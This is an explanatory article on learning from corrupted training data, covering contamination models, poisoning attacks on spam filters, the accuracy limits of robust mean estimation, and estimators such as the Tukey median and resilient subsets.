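# Learning from corrupted training data: robust mean estimation, data poisoning defences and their guarantees

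## The setting: a training set that an adversary has partly chosen

Learning from corrupted training data is the study of how to estimate a quantity, or fit a model, when someone hostile has chosen part of the data. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s under the name robust statistics. In computer security the same problem goes by the name data poisoning: an attack that adds or alters training data in order to change what a model learns. The basic question in the University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, is when one can recover a property of a distribution, such as its mean, from samples of which a fraction ε is corrupt. Few points change, but those few may change completely. (An adversary who leaves the training set alone and tampers with the inputs to a finished model poses a different problem.)

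An attacker can corrupt a spam filter's training data just by sending email. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, learns from emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate" and gives each word a score that rises when the word appears in spam. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, considered an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. Their attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. These emails enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, so the score of every ordinary word in them rises a little. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the emails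 are enormous. In a variant built on words from Usenet discussion groups, 204 emails held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole clean dataset.

Real spammers have also attacked Gmail's filter this way, by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

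An adversary who adds a single point to a training set can move its average by any amount. Suppose n − 1 clean points have average m and the adversary adds one point x. The new average is m + (x − m)/n, so the adversary can shift it by Δ by choosing x = m + nΔ. With 100 points in total, a shift of 50 requires a point 5,000 away from m. A value that extreme is easy to spot and has little effect on the median. The problem is harder when the adversary controls a few percent of the points, each point has hundreds of coordinates, and no single corrupted point looks unusual.

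### The game

Researchers describe the situation as a game with a fixed order of moves.

1. A distribution D, the distribution of interest, generates n independent clean samples. The learner does not know D, though it usually knows some general fact about it, for instance a limit on its variance.
2. The adversary acts. It knows the learner's algorithm, has unlimited computing power and controls a share ε of the training set, the corruption fraction. In some versions it also sees the clean samples.
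3. The learner receives the resulting points with no mark to tell inliers (points from D) from outliers (points the adversary put in), and outputs an estimate or a model.
4. The grade depends on D alone: the distance between the estimate and the true mean, say, or a classifier's loss on fresh clean examples.

A learner is therefore not judged on how well it fits the corrupted set. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe this as the main difference from agnostic learning, an older model in which the learner has to fit all the data, including the noise.

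This setting assumes that the adversary knows the learner's algorithm. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) defend the assumption on the ordinary security grounds that relying on secrecy is poor practice and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway.

### Mean, covariance and error, in two dimensions

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) draws the data points as dots, with clean points in blue and the adversary's additions in red. A green mark shows the mean μ of the blue points, which is their balance point. The learner has to find μ without seeing the colours.

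Euclidean error is the straight-line distance between the learner's estimate and μ. An estimate that is off by 3 units horizontally and 4 units vertically has error 5. With d coordinates, the error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each coordinate, so small errors in many coordinates can produce a large total error. For example, if each of 10,000 coordinates is off by 0.01, the total error is 1. Much of the research in this field aims for dimension-independent error, which depends on ε but does not grow with d.

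To find the variance of the dots in one direction, we project each dot perpendicularly onto a line in that direction and average the squared distances from the mean. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of numbers that gives the variance in every direction, which is vᵀΣv for a direction v of length 1. If Σ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two, the variance is 5 horizontally and 5 vertically, but 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. The cloud is therefore stretched along a 45-degree line, which the horizontal and vertical variances alone would not show. The largest variance in any direction, here 9, is the top eigenvalue of the covariance.

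This number matters because outliers that move the mean tend to raise it. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, and the adversary puts 5% of all points at a single spot 10 units from the true mean. The mean then moves by ε times the distance, which is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. *Robust Statistics*, lecture notes from MIT (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), uses the same formula for the shift. The variance in the direction of the spot rises from 1 to 5.7, while the variance at right angles to it stays just under 1.

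Guarantees are stated in O-notation. An error of O(ε) is at most a constant times ε, and an error of Ω(ε) is at least a constant times ε, where the constants do not depend on ε, the number of samples or the dimension. The notation omits the size of the constants, which can matter in practice, but it distinguishes rates such as ε and √ε, which differ by a factor of ten at ε = 0.01.

### What the adversary may see, add and delete

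In Huber contamination, the adversary picks an arbitrary distribution N before sampling begins. Every training point then comes from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN, that is, from D with probability 1 − ε and from N otherwise. The adversary can only add points, which dilutes the inliers evenly, so every region of the data keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its probability under D.

Contamination in total variation removes that last protection. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and here the adversary may replace D by any distribution within distance ε of it. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives an equivalent description, in which the adversary removes probability mass ε from D wherever it likes and adds the same mass elsewhere. Every Huber mixture qualifies, since its probability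 for an event A differs from D's by ε|N(A) − D(A)|, which is at most ε, but some distributions within ε of D are not Huber mixtures. With ε = 0.01, for example, an adversary in total variation can erase the top 1% of a country's incomes from the data, whereas Huber contamination leaves at least 99% of those incomes in place. The model also covers honest data from a distribution that only roughly matches the statistician's assumptions.

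Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n clean samples, removes up to εn of them and replaces them with anything it likes. Even the surviving inliers can mislead, because the adversary chose which ones to keep. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, prove that this adversary can imitate any adversary that replaces the clean distribution with one within total variation distance ε. Bahng and Zhang sketch a short proof. If two distributions are within distance ε, one can draw pairs, with one member from each distribution, that agree with probability at least 1 − ε. The strong adversary treats each clean sample as the first member of a pair, draws its partner, and replaces the sample with the partner wherever they disagree. The resulting data have exactly the same distribution as samples from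 the contaminated distribution. The number of replacements is random and can exceed εn, but it exceeds 2εn only with exponentially small probability, so the imitation requires at most doubling ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this doubling by letting the number of corruptions vary randomly around εn.

*Certified Defenses* uses an add-only poisoning model, in which the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and can add points but cannot change or remove existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this matches how systems gather data, since anyone can post a product review or open a user account, while altering stored records requires a break-in. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is also add-only. *Certified Defenses* defines ε as the ratio of poisoned to clean points, so its "30% poisoned data" makes up about 23% of the training set.

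| Model | Sees the clean samples | Adds outliers | Deletes inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | no | yes | no |
| Contamination in total variation | no | yes | yes |
| Add-only poisoning | yes | yes | no |
| Strong contamination | yes | yes | yes |

Huber contamination is the weakest of these models and strong contamination the strongest. Total variation contamination and add-only poisoning lie between them. Neither of these two contains the other, because the total variation adversary can delete clean data but can't see the samples first, while the add-only adversary sees the samples but can't delete any. A strong adversary can simulate an add-only one by deleting εn clean samples at random and replacing them with the points the add-only adversary would add. So, up to constant factors in ε, an algorithm that tolerates strong contamination tolerates every model in the table,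 and an impossibility proof for Huber contamination applies to them all.

The two extra powers, deleting points and seeing the samples first, help the adversary less than it might appear. Deletion alone does limited harm to a mean, because removing one point moves the average far only if the clean sample already held an extreme value. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands an adversary that commits in advance can be modified to withstand the corresponding adversary that sees the samples first, using polynomially more data.

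Papers name these models inconsistently. Learning theorists call strong contamination "nasty noise" in problems with labels, and *Robust Estimators* uses "full adversary" for nearly the same thing. Bahng and Zhang at one point give "Huber contamination" as a synonym for strong contamination, which conflicts with the usual meaning and with their own later ranking of the models. It is therefore safer to check each paper's definition than to rely on the name.

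### Why the mean is the central case

Mean estimation is relevant to data poisoning because most model training relies on averages. In gradient descent, the standard training method, each example i has a loss fᵢ(w) that measures how badly the model with parameters w handles it. The gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is the direction in which changing w increases this loss fastest. At every step, the algorithm averages the gradients over the training set and moves w a little in the direction opposite to that average.

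One outlier can dominate the average gradient. Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x and is trained with squared loss, so that an example's gradient is x(wx − y). At w = 0, each of 99 clean examples with x = 1 and y = 1 has gradient −1, so gradient descent increases w towards the correct value, 1. Adding a single example with x = 10 and y = −100, whose gradient is 1,000, changes the average over all 100 examples to 9.01, and gradient descent decreases w instead.

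A learner that could estimate the mean of the clean gradients despite the outliers would take nearly the same step as it would on clean data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) builds on the same observation. Outliers can have a large effect on the learned parameters only if their gradients are large and point systematically in one direction, and a robust mean estimator can detect this pattern.

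### Two older lines of work and four papers

Statistical work on this problem goes back to John Tukey, who studied samples from contaminated distributions in 1960, and Peter Huber, whose 1964 paper studied the mixture now named after him. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately. Over the following decades statisticians worked out most of the accuracy limits, but their good estimators took too long to compute in high dimensions. Huber wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, that such methods "break down by failing to give a timely answer", and he expected progress to come from heuristics and judgement, with little help from theorems.

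The other line comes from the theory of machine learning. In 1985 Leslie Valiant (not the Gregory Valiant of *Resilience*) proposed malicious noise, in which each training example independently has probability η of coming from an adversary, who may choose both the input and its label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li later showed that, for nearly every class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is about η when η is small. By contrast, when labels flip at random, many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate below, and bounded away from, one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Nasty noise strengthens Valiant's model by letting the adversary look at the whole sample and choose which examples to corrupt.

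The two lines of research met in 2016, when Diakonikolas and five co-authors, and independently Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, found efficient estimators for high-dimensional data. In 2009, Adam Klivans, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had already searched for outliers by their spread along particular directions in work on malicious noise, but the error of their method grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

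Citations to later papers are easy to confuse, because "Steinhardt et al. 2017" and "Diakonikolas et al. 2019" can each refer to two different works.

- *Resilience*, in which Steinhardt and colleagues (Charikar and Valiant) identify a simple condition on the clean points under which a learner can recover their mean after an adversary has added others.
- *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, in which Steinhardt and colleagues (Koh and Liang) compute approximate upper bounds on the loss that any add-only attack can cause to a classifier whose owner removes outliers before training.
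- *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, first public in 2016 and in its journal version in 2019, in which Diakonikolas and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with dimension-independent error for Gaussians and several other families of distributions.
- *Sever*, in which Diakonikolas and colleagues, Steinhardt among them, wrap an outlier filter around an ordinary training procedure, with theorems that hold under strong contamination and experiments in which the adversary only adds points.

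## What accuracy is possible and why simple estimators fall short

With clean data, the average of n points from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has an error of about √(d/n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. When an adversary controls a fixed share ε of the data, even the best estimator's error stops shrinking at a level that depends on ε and on what the learner can assume about the clean points.

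### Two Gaussians that no amount of data can separate

In the easiest version of the problem, the clean data come from a one-dimensional Gaussian, and the learner knows that its variance is 1 but does not know its mean. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the densities of two such Gaussians whose means are close together. If the clean data come from the first, the adversary adds noise where φ₂ is higher, and vice versa. In both cases the learner receives data with the same density, (1 − ε)·max(φ₁, φ₂). The noise makes up exactly a fraction ε of the data when the total variation distance between the two Gaussians is ε/(1 − ε). *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) writes out both noise distributions.

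The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) calculates that distance as about 0.4 times the gap between the means. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can make two Gaussians indistinguishable if their means are about 0.025 apart. In one of the two cases, the learner's error is then at least half that gap, 0.0127, even with unlimited data. In general the error is Ω(ε). This adversary uses only Huber contamination, so the bound also holds for the stronger models. It holds in any dimension because the two means can lie along any line.

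An adversary that can delete points as well as add them can make two distributions up to 2ε apart indistinguishable by presenting an equal mixture of them, which is within ε of each. At ε = 1/2, any adversary, even one that can only add points, can make any two distributions indistinguishable, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out, so guarantees of this kind need ε below 1/2.

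The error can level off at a small sample size. For one-dimensional data with variance σ², *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) gives the best possible error as a constant times σ(√(log(2/τ)/n) + √ε), where τ is the probability of failure. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is error from the corruption, which remains however much data is collected. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the two terms are equal at about 370 samples, and collecting more data beyond that reduces the error little.

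### Why heavier tails cost more

The learner has to assume something about the clean data to limit its error. Moving 1% of the probability of any distribution D to a single distant point gives a new distribution D′. A learner who sees data from D′ cannot tell whether the distant 1% is genuine, in which case the correct mean is that of D′, or the adversary's work, in which case it could be that of D. The gap between these two means grows without limit as the point moves farther away, so the possible error has no limit either.

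Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which each distribution takes one value, its mean, with probability ε, and no other value ever repeats. Without corruption, the learner can trivially find the mean by drawing samples until some value appears twice. An adversary that deletes the repeated value removes all information about the mean.

Limits on a distribution's tails, the parts far from its mean, rule out such cases. The error that corruption can cause then depends on how far from the mean a fraction ε of genuine data could plausibly lie, because the adversary can add fake points like these when they are absent or remove the real ones when they are present.

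A learner may know only that the clean data have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. A standard Gaussian with its top 1% removed is still sub-Gaussian, and its mean is about −0.027. If an adversary adds the missing 1% back as noise, the data form a Gaussian with mean 0, and the learner cannot tell whether the clean mean is 0 or −0.027. More generally, the top ε fraction of a Gaussian lies at a distance of order √log(1/ε) from the mean, so this learner cannot avoid an error of order ε√log(1/ε). A learner who knew that the clean data were Gaussian could rule out the truncated version.

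If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², genuine points can lie much further out. *Lecture 2* compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second has variance just under σ² and mean σ√ε, and the adversary can turn the first into the second by adding points. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the distant points are at 10 and the means differ by 0.1.

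The same construction covers the cases in between. Suppose the k-th moment, the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean, is at most about 1. A share ε of the data can then lie at distance ε^(−1/k) from the mean, which moves the mean by ε^(1−1/k). Lai and colleagues use this argument for k = 4. De Juan and Mazuelas report that the formula also holds for k between 1 and 2, where the variance can be infinite. As k falls towards 1, the exponent falls towards 0, so reducing ε hardly reduces the error.

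| What the learner can assume | Best possible error, up to a constant | Value at ε = 0.01 | Estimator that reaches it in one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with identity covariance | ε | 0.01 | median |
| Sub-Gaussian tails, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | trimmed mean |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | trimmed mean |
| Covariance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | trimmed mean |

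### One dimension: the median and the trimmed mean

No estimator can do better than the median for a one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below t. If the adversary adds a share ε of outliers far to the right, the median of all the data moves to the point t where (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2. At ε = 0.01 this gives t = 0.0127, exactly the lower bound from the two-Gaussian argument. Moving the outliers from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change the median, because it depends only on how many points lie on each side of it. An adversary that can also delete points on the left doubles the shift to about 0.025. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves that the median reaches error O(ε) with a sample of order 1/ε².

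This works because a Gaussian is symmetric, so its median and mean are equal. For a skewed distribution, the median can be a wrong estimate of the mean even without corruption. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model for waiting times, has a median of 0.69.

The trimmed mean handles skewed data. The learner sorts the points, discards a 2ε share from each end, and averages the rest. Outliers remain only if they lie among the clean points. If the variance is at most σ², Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of clean points beyond distance t from the mean to σ²/t², so nearly all clean points, and every remaining outlier, lie within a constant times σ/√ε of the mean. A share ε of points at that distance can move the average by at most a constant times ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε. Discarding some clean points shifts the average by the same order. For sub-Gaussian data, the remaining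 points lie within a distance of order √log(1/ε) of the mean, so the error is of order ε√log(1/ε).

On Gaussian data, the trimmed mean's error is larger than the median's by a factor of √log(1/ε), because outliers placed just inside the cut-off stay in the average at full weight. The median is not the best estimator under every assumption, however.

### One percent of outliers in 10,000 dimensions

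In high dimensions the natural extensions of these estimators fail. Let d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, and let the clean data come from a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The adversary places all its outliers at the point (1, 1, …, 1). Assume the sample is large enough for sampling error to be negligible. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about d/ε², or 100 million, points, but with a million points it would be only about 0.1, which is still small next to the errors below.

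Checking coordinates one at a time does not reveal the outliers, because each of their coordinates equals 1 and 16% of clean values are larger than that. Checking length does not reveal them either. The squared length of a clean point is a sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so clean points have length close to √10,000 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The outliers have length exactly 100, so a rule that discards unusually long points keeps all of them.

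**The mean** moves by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, gives the same answer because it returns the sample mean for a Gaussian with known covariance, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note in *Robust Estimators*.

**Pruning by distance** would help if the outliers were further away, since the learner can safely discard points at distance 1,000. But a threshold below about 100 would discard most of the clean data. In this example, pruning makes the estimate slightly worse. The outliers are at distance 99 from the corrupted mean and typical clean points are at distance 100, so discarding the furthest points removes clean ones first.

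**The coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each coordinate separately. In every coordinate, the 1% of points that are outliers lie on the same side, so each median moves by 0.0127, the smallest error any estimator could guarantee for a single coordinate. Across 10,000 coordinates, these errors combine to a Euclidean error of 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27. This is worse than the plain mean, because the outliers here lie only at 1, and a median shifts just as far for outliers at 1 as for outliers at 1,000.

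**The geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and software can find it quickly. Each data point in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force, whatever its distance. The outliers all pull in one direction, with total force 0.01. The clean points lie about 100 away on all sides, so when the estimate is a distance t from the true centre, their pulls combine into a restoring force of about 0.99 × t/100. The forces balance at t ≈ 1.01, which is the estimate's error. Lai and colleagues proved that the geometric median's error can grow as ε√d in general.

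All of these errors are about a hundred times the attainable error, which is on the order of 0.01. The adversary can also evade a search for duplicates by scattering the outliers instead of placing them all at one point. If it centres them on (0.7, …, 0.7) and adds independent noise of variance 0.51 to each coordinate, the outliers all differ, their lengths are still about 100, and the mean still moves by 0.7.

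### The Tukey median

The geometric median and distance pruning both depend on distances, which in high dimensions consist almost entirely of noise accumulated over thousands of coordinates. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) recommends projecting the data onto a few dimensions. Projecting a Gaussian with identity covariance onto any line gives a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, however large the dimension d is.

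The Tukey median uses every such projection at once. It is the point with the greatest depth, where the depth of a point y is the smallest share of the data that a hyperplane through y (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can leave on one side. A point at the edge of the data has depth near 0, and the centre of a symmetric cloud has depth about 1/2.

In the 10,000-dimensional example, the corrupted mean lies 1.0 from the true centre in the direction of the outliers. The hyperplane through the corrupted mean at right angles to that direction has only 16% of the clean data on its far side. The outliers add 1%, so the depth of the corrupted mean is at most about 0.17. The true centre has a depth of at least 0.495, because every hyperplane through it leaves half of the clean data on each side, so the corrupted mean cannot be the Tukey median.

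The general proof has the same form. If the adversary can replace a share ε of the data, the true mean keeps a depth of at least 1/2 − ε. For a point at distance r from the true mean, take the hyperplane through the point perpendicular to the line joining it to the mean. A share Φ(−r) of the clean data lies beyond this hyperplane, and the adversary can add at most ε, so the point's depth is at most Φ(−r) + ε. The deepest point must be at least as deep as the true mean, so Φ(−r) ≥ 1/2 − 2ε. For small ε, this means that r is at most about 5ε, or 0.05 when ε = 0.01, whatever the dimension. With a finite sample, the shares must be accurate in all directions at once, which requires on the order of d/ε² samples.

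Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, study the Tukey median's breakdown point, the smallest corruption fraction at which the adversary can push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions, it is 1/3 if the adversary can only add points and 1/4 if it can also delete them. In their example for 1/4, the clean data is spread equally over the four corners of a square. The adversary moves the data at one corner far above the square, forming a tall tetrahedron. Every point inside the tetrahedron has depth exactly 1/4, so the points near the distant tip are also Tukey medians. Without symmetry, the breakdown point in d dimensions falls to 1/(d + 1), which is about one point in 10,000 when d is 10,000.

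Computation is the more serious obstacle. The definition involves infinitely many directions, and computing the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

### Combining estimates over many directions

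A more explicit procedure reaches the same accuracy and shows where the time goes. Diakonikolas and Kane describe it for the Gaussian case.

1. Choose a finite set of directions so dense that every possible direction has a close neighbour in the set.
2. For each direction v in the set, project all the data onto v and take the median m_v. It lies within O(ε) of v·μ, the projection of the true mean.
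3. Find a point μ̂ whose projection onto every v in the set is within O(ε) of m_v. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it has a solution because μ itself meets all the conditions.

The projections of μ̂ and μ then differ by O(ε) in every direction in the set. Because the set is dense, one of its directions points nearly along the line from μ to μ̂, so the distance between μ and μ̂ is also O(ε). Replacing the median in step 2 with the trimmed mean gives an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)) for sub-Gaussian data and O(σ√ε) for bounded covariance. A learner with unlimited time can therefore achieve every rate in the table in any dimension.

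The coordinate-wise median is close to a version of this procedure that uses only d directions, which is too few. When d = 10,000, an error of 0.0127 in every coordinate is small along each axis but has a total length of 1.27. The number of directions must grow exponentially with d to guarantee that any large error is also large along at least one of them. For d = 10,000, 2^d is about 10^3010 directions.

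### Accurate or fast

For decades, the known methods for high-dimensional data were heuristics without guarantees, fast estimators whose error grew with a power of the dimension, or accurate estimators whose running time grew exponentially with it. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports that approximations to the Tukey median also got worse as the dimension rose.

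The NP-hardness result applies to arbitrary sets of points, so it does not rule out efficient algorithms for the much narrower class of inputs that a learner faces when assuming Gaussian data with a few outliers. The efficient algorithms of 2016 exploit this. Before then, someone with the 10,000-dimensional dataset could compute the coordinate-wise median and accept an error of 1.27, or aim for an error of order 0.01 with a procedure that would take impossibly long to run. The coordinate-wise median guarantees an error of 0.01 only if the adversary controls no more than about one point in 12,500.

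## Resilience: a condition that makes the mean recoverable

The accurate but slow estimators above rely on knowing something about the distribution D, such as how quickly its tails fall off. Steinhardt and colleagues instead require the clean points to be resilient, meaning that deleting any small fraction of them barely moves their mean.

In their version of the game, Alice, the adversary, receives a set S of (1 − ε)n clean points, adds εn points of her own, and passes all n points to Bob, the learner, who has to estimate the mean μ of S. Unlike the earlier game, this one involves no distribution, so the results apply to any resilient set of points.

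A cruder condition would be that S has a small diameter ρ. Bob could then discard points far from most of the others and reach an error of O(ερ). But ρ usually grows with the dimension, the same problem that made pruning by distance fail.

### The definition and Bob's strategy

A set S is (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S has a mean within σ of μ. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 8 have a mean of 4.5. Deleting 1 and 2 raises the mean to 5.5, and deleting 7 and 8 lowers it to 3.5. Deleting any other pair, or just one number, moves the mean by less than 1, so the set is (1, 0.25)-resilient around 4.5.

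Bob finds any subset of (1 − ε)n points that is as resilient as S and outputs its mean. Suppose Alice adds two points at 100, so that n = 10 and ε = 0.2. The plain average jumps to 23.6. Bob looks for eight points that are (1, 0.25)-resilient, and only S qualifies, because any choice that includes a 100 fails. For example, if he tries the points 2 to 8 together with 100, the mean is 5.5 after deleting 2 and 100 but 21.7 after deleting 2 and 3, and no centre is within 1 of both.

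Alice does better by adding 9 and 10. The numbers from 3 to 10 are exactly as resilient as those from 1 to 8, so Bob may choose them and answer 6.5, an error of 2. She cannot cause a larger error, for the following reason.

1. Let S′ be Bob's subset and μ′ its mean. S and S′ each leave out εn of the n points, so they have at least (1 − 2ε)n points in common.
2. These common points make up at least a share (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) of each set, which equals 1 − ε/(1 − ε).
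3. If both sets are (σ, ε/(1 − ε))-resilient, the mean of the common points is within σ of μ and also within σ of μ′.
4. So μ and μ′ are at most 2σ apart.

In the example, the common points are 3 to 8. Their mean, 5.5, is exactly 1 away from both 4.5 and 6.5.

Let σ*(δ) be the smallest σ for which S is (σ, δ)-resilient. Bob's error is then at most 2σ*(ε/(1 − ε)) for any ε below 1/2. Whatever points Alice adds, the damage is limited by how far deletions can move the mean of the clean set. Bob doesn't need to know σ, because he can pick the most resilient subset of the right size. The same overlap argument covers strong contamination, where the error is at most a small multiple of σ*(2ε) for the original sample.

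### Thin tails in every direction

If a fraction ε of the points is deleted and their mean is a distance a from μ, the mean of the remaining points moves by aε/(1 − ε) in the opposite direction. In the example, the deleted points 1 and 2 average 1.5, which is 3 below the mean, so the mean of the remaining points rises by a third of that distance, or 1.

The deletion that shifts the mean most along a given direction removes the points furthest along it. A set is therefore (σ, ε)-resilient around its mean exactly when it has thin tails in every direction, meaning that the furthest ε share of its points is on average no more than σ(1 − ε)/ε from the mean, measured along that direction.

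For a standard Gaussian in any dimension, the furthest 1% of points in any direction are on average 2.67 from the mean, which gives the shift of 0.027 mentioned earlier. In the earlier example with 1% of outliers at (1, 1, …, 1), Bob's error is at most about 0.054 if the sample is large enough, while the simple estimators were off by 1.0 or more. A subset that kept a tenth of those outliers would fail his test, because deleting the ones it kept would move its mean by about 0.1.

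The error rates for particular distributions follow from the tail condition in a few lines. Suppose the variance is at most σ₀² in every direction, and let a be the average distance of the furthest ε share along some direction. The squares of these distances average at least a², so these points alone contribute at least εa² to the variance. Hence a ≤ σ₀/√ε, and deleting the points moves the mean by at most

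ε/(1 − ε) · σ₀/√ε = σ₀√ε/(1 − ε).

If instead the k-th moment is at most σₖᵏ in every direction, the same steps give εaᵏ ≤ σₖᵏ. The mean then moves by at most σₖε^(1−1/k)/(1 − ε). Up to constants, these rates match the lower bounds of the previous section.

A finite sample can contain a few extreme points by chance. Bob can treat these as if Alice had added them, so only most of the sample needs to be resilient. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, most of the sample is resilient once it has about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² points, or some 200 million when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. The sample's k-th moments need about d^(k/2) points to come close to their true values, which is a trillion for the same d when k = 6.

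The definition of resilience works for any norm, or measure of length, and some problems need one other than the Euclidean. Suppose many users each supply k samples from the same distribution over a list of categories, and a share ε of the users is malicious. If a learner treats each user's averages as one point and measures distance by summing the absolute differences, it can learn the distribution to within O(ε√(log(1/ε)/k)) in total variation. With 100 samples per user, this error is a tenth of what it would be with one, because honest users' averages lie closer together and a false one must be closer to them to escape detection.

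### A core with bounded variance

Bob's strategy shows that recovery is possible, but the number of subsets makes it infeasible to compute. There are about 75 million subsets of the right size when 5 of 100 points are corrupt, and about 10^85 when 50 of 1,000 are.

Variance is much easier to check than resilience, since a computer can quickly find the top eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Bounded variance implies resilience, by the calculation above. The converse is false, because a resilient set can contain a few points extreme enough to make its variance very large. But Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if S is (σ, 1/2)-resilient in the Euclidean norm, at least half of its points form a core whose variance around μ is at most 288σ² in every direction.

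This bound does not depend on the dimension, which is surprising because each direction can have its own extreme points, and removing a few for each of thousands of directions could use up the whole set. The theorem guarantees that one choice of points to remove works for all directions at once. There is also a core containing a fraction 1 − ε of the points, and its variance is still O(σ²) if σ*(δ) shrinks as a power of δ larger than 1/2.

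The result requires the norm to be strongly convex, meaning that ‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖² ≥ 2‖x‖² + 2γ‖y‖² for some fixed γ > 0. The Euclidean norm has γ = 1, and for other norms the bound becomes 288σ²/γ. The theorem does not extend from variance to third moments. A counterexample is a set of n points, each at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. This set is (2/√n, 1/2)-resilient around the origin, but any half of it has a third moment of at least 2/n along some axis. That is at least √n/4 times σ³, a ratio that grows with the dimension.

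An efficient algorithm can therefore search for a large subset with bounded variance instead of a resilient one. Steinhardt and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that does this and achieves error O(σ₀√ε) for ε up to 1/4. Because it uses only the variance, its guarantee does not improve to ε^(3/4) when the clean data have bounded fourth moments. Many of the algorithms in the next section assume a stronger condition, stability, which also limits how much deleting points can change the variance.

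### When most of the data are bad

Let α be the share of good data. At α = 1/2, an adversary can make any two distributions indistinguishable. For example, the adversary can add a copy of the good data S shifted by a large distance L. Either copy could be the good one, so any single estimate of the mean is off by at least L/2 in one of the two cases. At α = 0.1, the adversary can add nine shifted copies, which leaves ten candidates for the good data.

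Bob can still give a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder returns several candidate messages if there are too many errors. Balcan and colleagues introduced the model in 2008, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) brought it to high-dimensional estimation.

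An overlap argument in *Resilience* explains why a short list is enough. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 points are good.

1. Bob picks out separate groups of at least 500 points, each so tightly structured that any 5% of its members have their mean near the group's centre. He continues until no further group exists, which gives at most 20 groups.
2. Fewer than 500 good points can be left over, because 500 of them would form another group.
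3. More than 500 good points are therefore inside the groups, so in at least one group they make up 5% or more of the members. That is at least 25 points.
4. The mean of these 25 or more points is near the group's centre. It is also near the true mean, because thin tails prevent even a small share of a resilient set from lying far away on average. So the group's centre is near the true mean.

In general, the list has at most 2/α entries, and one of them has error at most (16/α)σ*(α/4). For bounded k-th moments, the error bound is of order σₖα^(−1/k), or σ₀/√α when k = 2.

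This search also takes exponential time. Charikar and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that fits a separate estimate to every data point, confines the estimates to a small ellipse, and removes points that stretch the ellipse too far. If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction and n is at least d/α, the algorithm returns O(1/α) candidates, one of which is within O(σ√(log(2/α)/α)) of the true mean. Once α reaches 0.51, a single candidate is enough. The method extends to other learning problems, but its guarantees there are not always useful. For linear classification, its bound on the excess loss is a constant divided by √α, while a classifier that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69.

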